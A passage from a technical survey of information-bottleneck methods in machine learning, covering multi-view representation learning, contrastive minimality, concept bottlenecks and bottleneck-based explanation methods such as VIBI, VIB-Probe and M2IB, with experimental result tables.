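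They also state that any β up to 1 removes only superfluous information and keeps the codes sufficient, which isn't true in general. Since I(V₁;Z₁|V₂) = I(V₁;Z₁) − I(V₂;Z₁), the exact objective is equivalent to an ordinary bottleneck with V₂ as the target and a compression weight of β/(1 + β). In the three-bit example, the shared bits survive because this weight is always below 1. But for two jointly Gaussian views with a correlation of 0.5, the best code is pure noise once the weight reaches 0.25, as explained in the first section, and that corresponds to β = 1/3. So β = 1 can remove the information that two views share when they agree only approximately.

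### Handwritten digits, sketches and tagged photographs

Federici and colleagues' clearest results come from MNIST. They made two views of each digit by slightly shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing it and by corrupting 20% of the pixels. After training the encoders without labels, they fitted a simple classifier to the codes using either ten labelled digits or all 60,000.

The table compares the multi-view information bottleneck with three other methods. InfoMax retains as much information about the image as possible. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns a compressed code from which a decoder can reconstruct the image. The third method uses the multi-view loss with β = 0, which removes the compression term.

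| Method | Nats about the image | Nats about the label | Accuracy, 10 labels | Accuracy, 60,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InfoMax | 13.7 | 2.2 | 35.0% | 78.2% |
| VAE | 7.5 | 2.0 | 55.9% | 96.0% |
| Multi-view, β = 0 | 11.1 | 2.3 | 54.0% | 95.9% |
| Multi-view, β = 1 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 97.1% | 97.8% |

With ten labels, compression raised accuracy from 54.0% to 97.1%. The codes formed ten separate clusters, so one labelled example was enough to name each cluster. These figures use the Jensen–Shannon estimator, and switching to InfoNCE lowered the ten-label accuracy to 81.8%.

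The theory doesn't fully explain this success. Two distorted copies of the same image share details of the handwriting, such as the crossbar on a 7 or the loop in a 2, as well as the digit. A code that was sufficient for the other view would have to keep those details. Naming a digit takes 2.3 nats, so a code with 2.4 nats has almost no room for them. The code was therefore probably not sufficient for the other view, in which case the proof that it keeps the information about the label doesn't apply. A more likely explanation is that the digit survives distortion better than the details do, so compression removed the details first. Someone who wanted to use the code to identify the writer would have lost information that both views contained.

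As Federici and colleagues increased pixel corruption from zero, the codes lost more irrelevant information. But near 100% corruption, the views no longer shared information about the digit, and accuracy fell.

In the second experiment, the method searched for photographs that match a hand-drawn sketch. The Sketchy dataset, with extra photographs from ImageNet, has 73,002 photographs in 125 classes. For each of 6,250 test sketches, the method ranked all the photographs by the distance between their codes and the sketch's code. A photograph counted as correct if it belonged to the sketch's class.

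| Method | Mean average precision | Precision in the top 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triplet-AlexNet | 0.573 | 0.761 |
| DSH | 0.711 | 0.866 |
| GDH | 0.810 | not reported |
| Multi-view bottleneck | 0.856 | 0.848 |

Mean average precision is higher when all the correct photographs rank near the top. The multi-view bottleneck did best on that measure, but DSH, an earlier method designed for this task, was slightly better within the first 200 results.

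This experiment relied on class labels, because Federici and colleagues paired each sketch with a random photograph from the same class. The pairing ensures mutual redundancy, and the class was in effect the only thing the two views shared. The version with β = 0 scored 0.008, which is chance level for 125 classes, because nothing made the two encoders use the same coordinates. The divergence term aligns the codes as well as compressing them, and retrieval by distance is impossible without alignment, so the comparison with β = 0 doesn't isolate the benefit of compression.

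The third experiment is the most realistic because it uses MIR-Flickr photographs paired with the tags that users gave them. Federici and colleagues trained on about 750,000 pairs, then used up to 10,000 labelled photographs to train a classifier for 38 topics. With few labels, β = 1 was much more accurate than smaller values. With all the labels, it was slightly less accurate, and β = 0.001 did about as well as no compression.

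They attribute the loss at β = 1 to tags that omit part of what the picture shows. One photograph is labeled "clouds", "sky" and "structures", but its tags include "building" and "colors" and not "clouds" or "sky". A code that keeps only the information the photograph shares with such tags may lose information about the sky. With few labeled examples, this loss matters less than the benefit of a simpler code.

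Abdelaleem, Nemenman and Martini (2023), in *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck*, tested a related method, DVSIB, on pairs of different images of the same digit, one rotated and rescaled and the other with a noisy background. DVSIB compresses both views, makes the codes informative about each other, and trains each code to reconstruct its own view. A linear classifier was 97.8% accurate on the codes for the noisy images, compared with 96.3% for a VAE that used one view and 90.8% for the raw pixels. These are the best results over many settings of each method.

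Doubling the training set also helped DVSIB more than the VAE, reducing errors by about 21% compared with 13%. As with Sketchy, though, the researchers used labels to form the pairs, which shared only the digit.

### Replacing mutual information with entropy

Federici and colleagues' method needs random encoders and a critic. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MVEB*, removed both. If the encoder has no randomness, Z₁ is fixed once V₁ is known, so they reduce the penalty to H(Z₁|V₂), the uncertainty about the code given the other view. The reward is I(Z₁;V₂) = H(Z₁) − H(Z₁|V₂). With a weight of λ on the penalty, the loss becomes

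(λ + 1) H(Z₁|V₂) − H(Z₁).

They scale every code to length one, which places the codes on a sphere, and model Z₁ given V₂ as a cluster centred on Z₂. After bounding the first term and treating both views alike, they obtain

−average of Z₁·Z₂ − β × average of H(Z₁) and H(Z₂).

The first term pulls the two codes of the same image together, and the second spreads the codes of different images over the sphere. Here a larger β means less compression, the opposite of Federici and colleagues' convention.

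Wen and colleagues used MVEB to train a ResNet-50 on distorted copies of ImageNet photographs, then froze it and fitted a linear classifier to its codes. The classifier reached 76.9% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for the best earlier method and 76.5% for a network trained on the labels. Without six extra small crops of each photograph, MVEB reached 74.6%, barely above the 74.3% of an earlier method called BYOL. When they fine-tuned the whole network with labels for 1% of the photographs, MVEB reached 57.5%, compared with 55.0% for the best alternative.

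These results don't establish that the codes are minimal. For a continuous code without randomness, the term that Wen and colleagues drop is minus infinity, not zero. The superfluous information is then infinite unless V₂ determines Z₁ exactly. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy described the same difficulty for ordinary networks. The loss still measures how closely the codes of two views agree, but not how much superfluous information remains.

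*MEASURE* (Jo, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to sleep staging, which classifies brain recordings as wakefulness, dreaming or another stage. Models often do badly on new patients because the signals vary with age and health. *MEASURE* treats recordings of the same stage as views of each other, so the superfluous information includes traits of the individual. Its loss, applied at several layers of the network, also spreads out the codes from the same person.

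On people who were not in the training data, accuracy rose from 86.2% to 87.3% on a dataset of 20 people and from 88.0% to 88.3% on one of 62. The second gain is small compared with the differences between groups of test subjects. Applying the loss only to the last layer gave 85.9% and 87.9%, slightly worse than the original model. The paper suggests that compressing only the last layer makes the lower-level features less informative, even though they capture patterns that differ between sleep stages.

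### When only one view has the information

Mutual redundancy is an assumption about a task, and people often train codes before they know the tasks. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, calculate the cost when it fails. For a task T and a minimal sufficient code Z₁,

I(V₁;T) = I(Z₁;T) + I(V₁;T|V₂).

The code loses exactly the information about the task that V₁ contains and V₂ doesn't. If two three-bit images share only the shape and the task is to identify the first image's background, the code loses the entire background bit. Wang and colleagues give the example of a video and its soundtrack, which may share enough information to identify a person but not enough to track an object across the screen.

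They tested this on contrastive learning, which trains encoders to make Z₁ and Z₂ informative about each other and has no compression term. They argue that its codes are already close to minimal because all the supervision for one view comes from the other. As a remedy, they add a reward for I(V₁;Z₁), which a bottleneck would penalize. One way to increase I(V₁;Z₁) is to train a decoder to reconstruct the image from the code.

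The table shows results for SimCLR, a standard contrastive method whose views are randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of an image. The encoder was trained on CIFAR-10, and a linear classifier was then fitted for each dataset.

| Test data | SimCLR | With reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| Textures | 29.5% | 33.7% |
| Traffic signs | 92.4% | 95.8% |
| Flowers | 42.8% | 54.2% |

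The extra information made no difference on the original dataset but helped on the others, most of all on flowers. Recolouring probably contributed to the gain on flowers, because colour helps to tell them apart and recolouring makes it unreliable as shared information. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained an encoder on CIFAR-10's labels instead of on paired views. Adding a similar reward for retaining information raised the encoder's accuracy on flowers from 46.1% to 53.2% and left its accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost unchanged. Training with the correct labels for one task therefore doesn't ensure that an encoder keeps the information another task needs.

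Wen and colleagues reply that for ordinary image distortions, either view is nearly sufficient for later tasks, so information found in only one view can be ignored. As evidence, they report that MVEB's frozen features beat those of other methods on nine of 11 further datasets. But this comparison doesn't include a version of MVEB that keeps the unshared information, so it doesn't show that this information can be ignored.

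The scale of training may explain part of the disagreement. When Wang and colleagues trained on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10, reconstruction improved accuracy on flowers by only one percentage point, from 93.5% to 94.5%. The reconstruction term seems to recover less when the training set is larger and more varied. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their assumption tends to hold for transfer to new datasets but may not hold for tasks on the training data.

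### Keeping shared and private information

A method trained with labels can keep information found in only one view if it helps and discard it otherwise. Qi Wang and colleagues' *Deep multi-view information bottleneck* (2019) is an early example. Federici and colleagues point out that it needs labels to train its representation.

The simplest supervised approach is to join all the views into one large input and apply the ordinary bottleneck. According to Huang, El Gamal and El Gamal (2022), in *On The Multi-View Information Bottleneck Representation*, the complexity of this grows exponentially with the number of views. They instead learn a consensus code from all the views and then a complement for each view. The complement for view i minimises

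γ I(Zᵢ;Vᵢ|C) − I(Zᵢ;Y|C),

where C is the consensus code and γ is the price of compression. A complement therefore gains nothing by repeating the consensus. Suppose two three-bit images share only the shape, and the label is the shape together with the first image's background. The consensus can hold the shape and the first complement the background, while the noise stays out because it costs γ and predicts nothing.

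When the views have little in common, a consensus isn't worth computing, so Huang and colleagues process the views in order, with each new code adding only what the earlier ones lack. Both the consensus and sequential versions assume that the views are independent once the label is known. This assumption differs from mutual redundancy, since two medical tests with independent errors satisfy it, but the second still adds information about the disease.

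Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Distillation for Multi-View Learning*, also warn that the information shared by all views may not be enough for the task. They first preserve the information that predicts the label, then give more weight to the parts that are consistent across views. To avoid estimating mutual information, they train each code to give the same predictions as the full observation it came from. If that observation is sufficient for the label and the predictions match exactly, the code is sufficient too. Their method accepts any number of views, whereas Federici and colleagues' handles two.

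Without labels, a method can still store the information private to each view separately, but it can't identify which parts are useful. Abdelaleem and colleagues tested a version of DVSIB with an additional private code for each view, and on the noisy digits it tied with the version without private codes. This is unsurprising, because the test measured only the digit, which was also the only thing the views shared. A task that depended on an image's rotation or background would test the private codes better.

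### What ordinary contrastive training leaves in

Wang and colleagues claim that contrastive codes are already close to minimal, partly because adding Federici and colleagues' divergence term to SimCLR changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on every dataset. They concluded that the term had little left to remove. This evidence is indirect, and they chose the term's weight by accuracy on the original dataset, which could favour a weight too small to remove much.

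Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2025) measured the unshared information directly in *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck*. They used artificial images with known properties, such as an object's shape, size, colour and location. One view was the image, and the other was a list of all but one of its properties. If contrastive training removed everything unshared, the image's code would contain nothing about the missing property.

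They trained a linear classifier to predict that property from the code. The table shows, for three datasets, how much of the uncertainty about the property the code removed.

| Missing property | DSprites | MPI3D | Shapes3D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location | 16.1% | 12.4% | 8.5% |
| Shape | 77.1% | 10.3% | 8.7% |
| Size | 66.3% | 37.8% | 7.2% |
| Object colour | not tested | 68.8% | 54.1% |

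A more powerful classifier might find more information, so these figures are lower bounds. Contrastive codes are therefore not reliably minimal, and how much unshared information they retain depends on the property, the data and the network. Deeper encoders removed more, and a small vision transformer retained much less about location than a convolutional network did.

The 2025 paper *Can multimodal representation learning by alignment preserve modality-specific information?* raises the opposite concern. It proves, for a linear model, that aligning two kinds of data loses information when each contributes something different about the target. The model predicts one view's code from the other's, which is not quite contrastive learning. The two findings are compatible because neither kind of training rewards unshared information. Some of it may survive by accident, but neither method guarantees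 that it will be kept or removed.

Almudévar and colleagues think this leftover information causes the modality gap, the tendency of image and text codes to occupy separate regions even when they describe the same thing. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reports that models like CLIP still often have a pronounced gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several rival explanations for the gap, including the random starting weights, the contrastive loss and insufficient training. It also notes two studies in which narrowing the gap after training could make later tasks harder.

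Almudévar and colleagues remove the unshared information by adding the squared distance between the two codes to the contrastive loss. This term is Federici and colleagues' divergence with a fixed spread. It limits only the unshared part of each code, which is what a multi-view bottleneck needs, but they wrongly present it as an upper limit on everything a code contains about its own view. If both encoders output only the shape, the distance is zero, although each code contains one bit.

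In tests on the artificial images, a heavier weight on the compression term removed more unshared information, but also some shared information. The term worked less well when the network could adjust the contrastive loss's temperature, which controls how sharply the loss separates matched from mismatched pairs. The network then learned a lower temperature, which tends to preserve unshared information. At the highest weights, nearly as much unshared information remained as with no compression term.

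They also trained a model to caption photographs and to match photographs with captions. CIDEr measures how closely the generated captions resemble those written by people. The last two columns show how often the correct match ranked first.

| Weight on the distance | CIDEr | Finding the caption | Finding the photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 91.7 | 64.2% | 52.3% |
| 0.01 | 92.3 | 64.0% | 52.3% |
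| 0.1 | 93.0 | 63.0% | 50.4% |
| 0.3 | 90.5 | 59.6% | 47.1% |

A moderate compression weight improved the captions slightly but made matching worse. Details that a caption-writing model can't use may still help distinguish one photograph from thousands of similar ones. At a weight of 0.3, the captions were worse than with no compression.

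## Why is a good compressed representation not yet an explanation?

The multi-view experiments measured how well a code supports a task, such as recognising a digit or finding the photographs that match a sketch. An explanation must show a person what a particular model's decision depended on, and a code can do well on every task without showing this.

### Two separate choices

Bottleneck methods differ in whether they use single inputs or paired views, and in whether they aim to solve a task or explain a trained model. These two choices are independent, and all four combinations exist. They are easy to confuse because VIBI explains models using single inputs, while the best-known multi-view methods solve tasks.

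| | Solve a task | Explain a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One input | Variational information bottleneck | VIBI |
| Paired views | Multi-view bottleneck | M2IB |

*Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) introduces M2IB, a method that makes attribution maps for models that match images with captions.

| Method | What it compresses | Target | Who or what reads the result | What counts as success |
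| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variational information bottleneck | The input | The true label | A decoder network | Few errors on new inputs, including inputs altered to fool the network |
| VIBI | The input, by selecting chunks | The black box's output | A person, and the approximator | The approximator agrees with the black box, and people can use the chunks |
| Multi-view bottleneck | Each view | The other view | A classifier or a search by distance | High accuracy with few labels, or correct matches |
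| M2IB | A hidden layer for the image or the caption | The model's code for the other one | A person | The map marks the relevant regions and words |

The form a compressed representation can take depends heavily on who or what reads it. In the MNIST test of Alemi and colleagues, the decoder read 256 numbers per image. It trained together with the encoder, so it could adapt to whatever code the encoder produced, which a person can't do.

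Alemi and colleagues also trained a version that encodes each image as only two numbers. At β = 0.1 it still classified well, but the codes for different images of the same digit overlapped so much that it would be hard to tell which image a code came from. This overlap doesn't hurt classification and may help the network resist altered images. But someone who wants to know why the network classified a particular image as a 7 needs a result that can be traced back to that image.

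### A black box that uses only the background

In the earlier three-bit image example, the black box wrongly returns the background b instead of the shape s. Here each bit is a chunk, and VIBI displays one of them.

If VIBI displays the background, the approximator can reproduce every answer, and its prediction loss is zero. If VIBI always displays the shape or always displays the noise, the approximator can only guess. So training favours the background, which is the right explanation.

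The explainer could also reach zero loss by signalling, for example by displaying the shape when b is 0 and the noise when b is 1. But if the reference distribution matches the masks the explainer uses, the compression term favours the right explanation here, because it penalises a mask that changes with b but not one that always displays the background.

If a multi-view bottleneck is trained on pairs of these images that share the shape s and background b but have different noise, its minimal sufficient code is (s, b). Training doesn't use the black box, so the code is the same whichever black box one wants to explain.

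| What the black box returns | Chunk that VIBI should display | Multi-view code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The background | The background | Shape and background |
| The shape | The shape | Shape and background |
| The noise | The noise | Shape and background |
| Always "yes" | Any one chunk | Shape and background |

When the black box returns the noise, the multi-view code lacks the only bit that affects the output. VIBI has a smaller problem with the black box that always outputs "yes". No chunk affects that output, so a strict bottleneck would show nothing, but VIBI has to show one chunk because the user set k to 1.

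The M2IB paper by Wang and colleagues gives a simpler example of the same fault. An edge detector can turn a photograph into a plausible-looking map, but the map doesn't depend on the model, so it can't explain the model.

One could learn about the black box by fitting a classifier from the multi-view code to the black box's answers and seeing which coordinates the classifier uses. In the background example, it would use b and ignore s. But the information about the black box would come entirely from this extra step, which makes the black box's output the target. The step also works only if the background has its own coordinate, which the bottleneck objective doesn't ensure.

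### The same information in an unreadable form

Achille and Soatto's point that a reversible recoding is just as minimal has a short proof. Let Z′ = f(Z), where f is reversible, so anyone who has Z′ can work out Z. Processing cannot add information, and Z′ comes from Z, so

I(X;Z′) ≤ I(X;Z).

But Z also comes from Z′, so

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Z′).

Therefore I(X;Z′) = I(X;Z), and the same argument with Y in place of X gives I(Z′;Y) = I(Z;Y). Both codes then have the same value of I(Z;Y) − βI(X;Z) at every β, and if one is sufficient or minimal, so is the other.

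In the three-bit example, we can replace the code (s, b) with (s xor b, b), where s xor b is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they agree.

| Shape s | Background b | Code (s, b) | Code (s xor b, b) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both codes assign a different value to each combination of shape and background, so both contain two bits about the image. But only (s, b) has a coordinate for shape. In the recoded version, neither coordinate alone has any information about the shape, although the two together determine it. A linear classifier can read the shape perfectly from (s, b) but gets at most 75% right from (s xor b, b). Flipping the second coordinate of the recoded version, which looks like the coordinate for background, also changes the shape.

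Some researchers treat this insensitivity to form as an advantage. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) study each layer of a network as a single variable, so they count two layers as equivalent if a reversible map connects them, even when their neurons encode entirely different features. They also call interpreting a single neuron practically meaningless, because many different networks perform almost equally well. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) uses the property to check a formula that approximates mutual information, since the formula should also give the same value after a reversible change of variables.

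Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby admit that mutual information has a serious drawback, because it can't distinguish a simple rule from an arbitrary one. With 12 on-off inputs there are 4,096 possible patterns. A rule that returns the first input shares one bit with the pattern, and so does a rule that answers "yes" to 2,048 patterns picked at random. To address this, they add noise to the rule, so that the probability of each label depends on how close a pattern is to the boundary between labels. This helps measure how complex a rule is, but (s, b) and (s xor b, b) still score the same.

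Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, tested how much the form of a code matters in practice. They cut MNIST digits in half and trained encoders to make the codes for the top and bottom halves informative about each other. The encoders were reversible, so the true mutual information between the codes never changed. Training on an estimate of it still made the codes better for linear classification than the raw pixels, on which a linear classifier reached about 85% accuracy. The researchers then trained an encoder of the same reversible design to make linear classification as hard as possible, and its codes did significantly worse than the raw pixels. They conclude that these methods owe their success more to the design of the network and the estimator than to mutual information. They also note that a linear classifier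 would probably do worse on the bits of a PNG file than on the image's pixels, even though the file preserves every pixel.

Federici and colleagues cite this work to criticise methods that only maximise information, because any reversible encoder reaches the maximum. Their own loss removes information that the views don't share, but it doesn't determine the coordinates either. Recoding both views in the same way leaves I(Z₁;Z₂) and the divergence D unchanged. For example, when all the spreads are equal, one can apply the same rotation to every code. Each coordinate becomes a mixture of the old ones, but the distances between codes don't change, so a search for photographs that match a sketch returns the same results.

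### How VIBI stays readable

VIBI can only select chunks, so it can't display s xor b, which no chunk of the image contains. Bang and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that how information is represented may substantially affect interpretability, and that mutual information doesn't capture this effect. VIBI handles this by always returning the same kind of output, a set of original words or patches.

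The price is that the best selection may be far from minimal in the strict sense. Suppose the black box returns s xor b.

| Representation | Bits about the image | Bits about the answer | Could VIBI display it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s xor b | 1 | 1 | no |
| s | 1 | 0 | yes |
| (s, b) | 2 | 1 | yes |
| (s, b, n) | 3 | 1 | yes |

The minimal sufficient representation is the single bit s xor b. The smallest sufficient selection, (s, b), contains twice as much information, so half of it is superfluous by the definition in the first section. A person would still prefer the selection, since it shows which parts of the image matter. But it doesn't show how the black box combines them, and a black box that returned "yes" only when both bits were 1 would lead to the same selection.

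The smallest sufficient set of input chunks can carry much more information than the smallest sufficient representation. If a black box reports whether a photograph is bright overall, its answer is one bit, but no small set of patches is enough to determine it. Calling a VIBI explanation minimal can therefore mean at most that no smaller selection from the chunks the user defined would do as well.

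Another way to get readable coordinates is to supply the meanings as labels. A concept bottleneck model predicts through coordinates that each have to predict a concept named by a person. In the three-bit example, with shape and background as the concepts, this rules out (s xor b, b) because its first coordinate doesn't predict the shape.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that training a coordinate to predict its concept doesn't stop it from containing other information. A single coordinate could even encode the whole input and still predict its concept. The paper adds a bottleneck to each coordinate by penalising information that can't be predicted from the concept alone. Suppose the shape coordinate should be 3 for a square, but the background moves it to 2.5 or 3.5. With the paper's standard deviation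 of 1, either shift adds 0.5²/2 = 0.125 nats to the penalty, so training pushes the coordinate back towards 3 for every square.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead penalises the information in the concept layer as a whole, and reports substantially less of this leakage. By the recoding argument, reversibly rearranging the layer doesn't change the exact penalty, so the concept labels still have to give each coordinate its meaning. Both methods need people to label the concepts and train a model to be readable, so neither helps someone explain an existing model.

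### XCR: the same method with a different target

Explanation-based counterfactual retraining (XCR), by Liu and colleagues, uses VIBI's explainer and approximator but takes the true label as the target. The earlier comparison with VIBI covered only XCR's first stage. In the second stage, XCR retrains the black box on the original images and copies that show only the selected patches.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge the change of purpose, writing that the key is "not to explain the existing black-box model but to extract useful features". They argue, fairly, that VIBI's explanations may reflect the explainer's own structure and parameters more than the black box's. But XCR's first stage removes the black box's output from the loss, and that output was the only connection between the selection and the black box. In the three-bit example, XCR would display the shape even though the black box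 returns the background.

XCR works well as a way to solve a task. On CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial corruption, the retrained network was 80.6% accurate, compared with 72.9% after ordinary training, and it was no less accurate on clean photographs. It also gave the same answer from an eighth of the patches as from the whole photograph 97.2% of the time. But the network had by then trained on partial images of exactly this kind, which weakens that figure as evidence for the explanations. The figure also describes only the retrained network, and the original one may have used other patches.

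Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) gave the distinction its usual name in their paper *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, then explained it with two versions of Shapley values, the game-theory scores that SHAP uses. One version gave no credit to body mass index, which the model didn't use, while the other gave it some because it is correlated with features the model did use.

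Which version is better depends on the question. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the bank's model responds to. Chen and colleagues changed applicants' top-ranked features to average values, and the predicted risk of default fell much more when the ranking used scores that were true to the model. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response uses a model only as a tool for learning about the biology. In a simulation with 40 causal genes among 1,000, the scores that were true to the data identified more of the causal genes. XCR's selections are true to the data, so they could suit the biologist but not the applicant.

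The applicant's purpose requires making the black box's output the target, as VIBI does, but that may not be enough. Suppose the background always matches the shape in the available images. A black box that uses the shape and one that uses the background then give identical answers, so VIBI would train on identical data for both and could produce different explanations only by chance. Telling the two apart requires running the black box on altered images, which is not part of VIBI's training. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), a method for users who have a model's predictions but can't run the model, treats explanations that are true to the model as unavailable in that situation.

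### VIB-Probe: compressing a model to find its mistakes

VIB-Probe, the hallucination detector by Zhang and colleagues, is borderline for a different reason. It does examine a particular model, because it compresses the outputs of that model's attention heads into 256 numbers. But a linear classifier then uses those numbers to predict whether the model's output is correct.

Compression helps VIB-Probe detect hallucinations. On M-HalDetect, a set of detailed image descriptions in which about a quarter of the segments are hallucinated, it scored 82.4% on the model LLaVA-v1.5 and 80.8% on Qwen2.5-VL. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be about 25% for random guessing. Without the compression term, the scores fell to 71.9% and 67.3%. VIB-Probe benefits much more clearly from compression than VIBI did, but the benefit is better classification rather than an explanation.

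The three-bit example shows why a perfect error detector may still explain little. Suppose a model's hidden layer contains both the shape bit s and the background bit b. The correct answer is s but the model returns b, so it is wrong exactly when the two bits differ. The minimal sufficient code for detecting its errors is therefore s xor b. This code shows when the model is wrong, but not which bit it used, because a model that returned s when the correct answer was b would have the same code.

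Zhang and colleagues come closer to an explanation in their second step, when they weaken the heads that most influence the detector's warning. On LLaVA-v1.5, this reduced the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 59.3% to 44.9%. Like VIBI's chunks, the heads are identifiable parts of the original system. We could credit the detector with finding the right heads only if weakening the same number of randomly chosen heads led to a smaller improvement.

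## Can paired views be used to explain a model?

Paired views can be used to explain a model if the model itself turns one of them into the target. M2IB, by Wang and colleagues, uses paired views this way for image–text models such as CLIP. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, both trained on 400 million image–text pairs. Each encoder outputs an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The cosine similarity between an image's embedding and a text's embedding measures how well the two match. The similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

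To explain an image, M2IB uses CLIP's embedding of the caption as the target. To explain a caption, it uses the embedding of the image. If X is the input to explain, Z a noisy version of one of its hidden layers and E the embedding of the other input, M2IB maximises

I(Z;E) − β I(X;Z).

M2IB requires no labels. Unlike the multi-view bottleneck, it leaves the encoders unchanged, and it doesn't depend on mutual redundancy because it isn't preserving information for a later task.

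### How the objective becomes a cosine similarity

M2IB takes its noisy mask from IBA, with one simplification. Each activation f becomes

Z = λf + σ(1 − λ)ε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise. IBA gives the noise the mean and spread that each activation has over many images. M2IB's noise has a mean of zero, and the user chooses a single σ for the layer. M2IB therefore needs no other images, but the later layers may receive noise unlike anything they normally process.

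The compression term is the upper bound of Alemi and colleagues, with a standard Gaussian as the reference. With σ = 1, an activation that M2IB replaces completely has a divergence of zero, as in IBA. Wang and colleagues also tried σ² = 0.1. The same activation then has a divergence of 0.70 nats even though it carries no information about the image, so the absolute scores no longer measure information.

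The prediction term, or fit, is their lower bound, which rewards a high average of log q(e|z). Here q(e|z) is a Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every direction. Its centre is g(z), the embedding that CLIP's remaining layers compute from the noisy activations, so

log q(e|z) = −½‖e − g(z)‖² + constant.

CLIP scales both embeddings to length one, so the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 cos(e, g(z)). Substituting this gives

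log q(e|z) = cos(e, g(z)) + constant.

M2IB therefore maximises the average cosine similarity minus β times the divergence. For example, increasing the similarity from 0.3 to 0.4 reduces the squared distance from 1.4 to 1.2 and raises the log-density by 0.1.

The variance of 1 is only a convention. With a variance of v, the fit would be cos(e, g(z))/v, which has the same effect as multiplying β by v. The fit therefore doesn't measure how many bits about the caption the mask keeps.

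M2IB also fits a new mask for every pair, so E is a fixed list of numbers for each pair. In practice, the method looks for the least informative activations that still produce an embedding close to the caption's.

### A match, not a class decision

The resulting map explains why this image and this text match. People also use CLIP as a classifier, by comparing an image with several captions and choosing the most similar one. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.28 to "a dog" and 0.26 to "a cat", and a patch of fur adds 0.05 to both. The fur contributes to the match with "a dog", so M2IB should highlight it, but it doesn't affect which of the two captions is chosen. To explain that choice, the target would have to be the difference between the two similarities.

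M2IB also maximises the similarity instead of preserving CLIP's original score. If a photograph shows a dog and a car but the caption mentions only the dog, masking the car may bring the image's embedding closer to the caption's. IBA had a similar problem when its masks made a classifier more accurate than it was without them.

The maps for the image and the caption are separate. With the caption "a dog and a car", the image map may mark both objects and the caption map both nouns, but neither map shows which noun refers to which object. A user can find some of these matches by shortening the caption to "a dog", since Wang and colleagues show that the highlighted area changes with the text.

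Other methods score the connections directly. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) notes that CLIP's similarities come from interactions between the two inputs, and uses a generalisation of integrated gradients to score every combination of a text token and an image patch. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) introduces FIxLIP, which scores such interactions with tools from game theory. A survey, *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), distinguishes how much information reaches the output, which bottleneck methods measure, from what kind it is. Two inputs can provide the same information, each can provide its own, or the information may exist only in their combination.

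### Tests on web photographs and chest X-rays

Wang and colleagues tested M2IB on 2,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with captions, and on 500 pairs from MS-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays with descriptions of the findings. For the X-rays, they used a version of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned on radiology data. They fitted each mask the same way per-sample IBA does.

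They used four measures:

- Confidence drop is the average fall in similarity when only the important parts remain. For images, they multiplied the pixels by the map, and for text they kept the top half of the tokens. A rise counts as zero.
- Confidence increase is the share of pairs whose similarity rises in the same test.
- ROAR+ replaces the most important parts with uninformative values and fine-tunes CLIP on the damaged pairs. The score is the percentage by which this raises the loss on intact pairs, compared with fine-tuning on undamaged data.
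- Localisation compares the highlighted area of an X-ray with boxes drawn around the finding. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area that either one covers.

The table compares M2IB with the best of five other methods on each measure. Lower is better for confidence drop, and higher is better for the rest.

| Input | Measure | M2IB | Best other method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
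| Web images | Confidence drop | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Web images | Confidence increase | 41.6% | 37.4% |
| Web images | ROAR+ | 10.6% | 7.7% |
| Web captions | Confidence drop | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Web captions | Confidence increase | 38.6% | 46.9% |
| Web captions | ROAR+ | 60.4% | 53.6% |
| X-rays | Confidence drop | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| X-rays | Confidence increase | 45.9% | 35.1% |
| X-rays | ROAR+ | 38.7% | 25.5% |
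| X-rays | Localisation | 22.6% | 21.7% |
| X-ray descriptions | Confidence drop | 2.28 | 1.16 |
| X-ray descriptions | Confidence increase | 35.5% | 57.2% |
| X-ray descriptions | ROAR+ | 16.3% | 15.8% |

M2IB did best on images, most clearly on the X-rays. The confidence increase measure is somewhat biased towards M2IB, because raising the similarity of a masked input is close to what M2IB optimises. On the X-ray descriptions, M2IB was far behind RISE, which tries many random masks and records how the similarity changes. Wang and colleagues explain that a short text has few possible masks, so a method like RISE can test nearly all of them. RISE took 7.8 seconds per pair, compared with 1.2 for M2IB.

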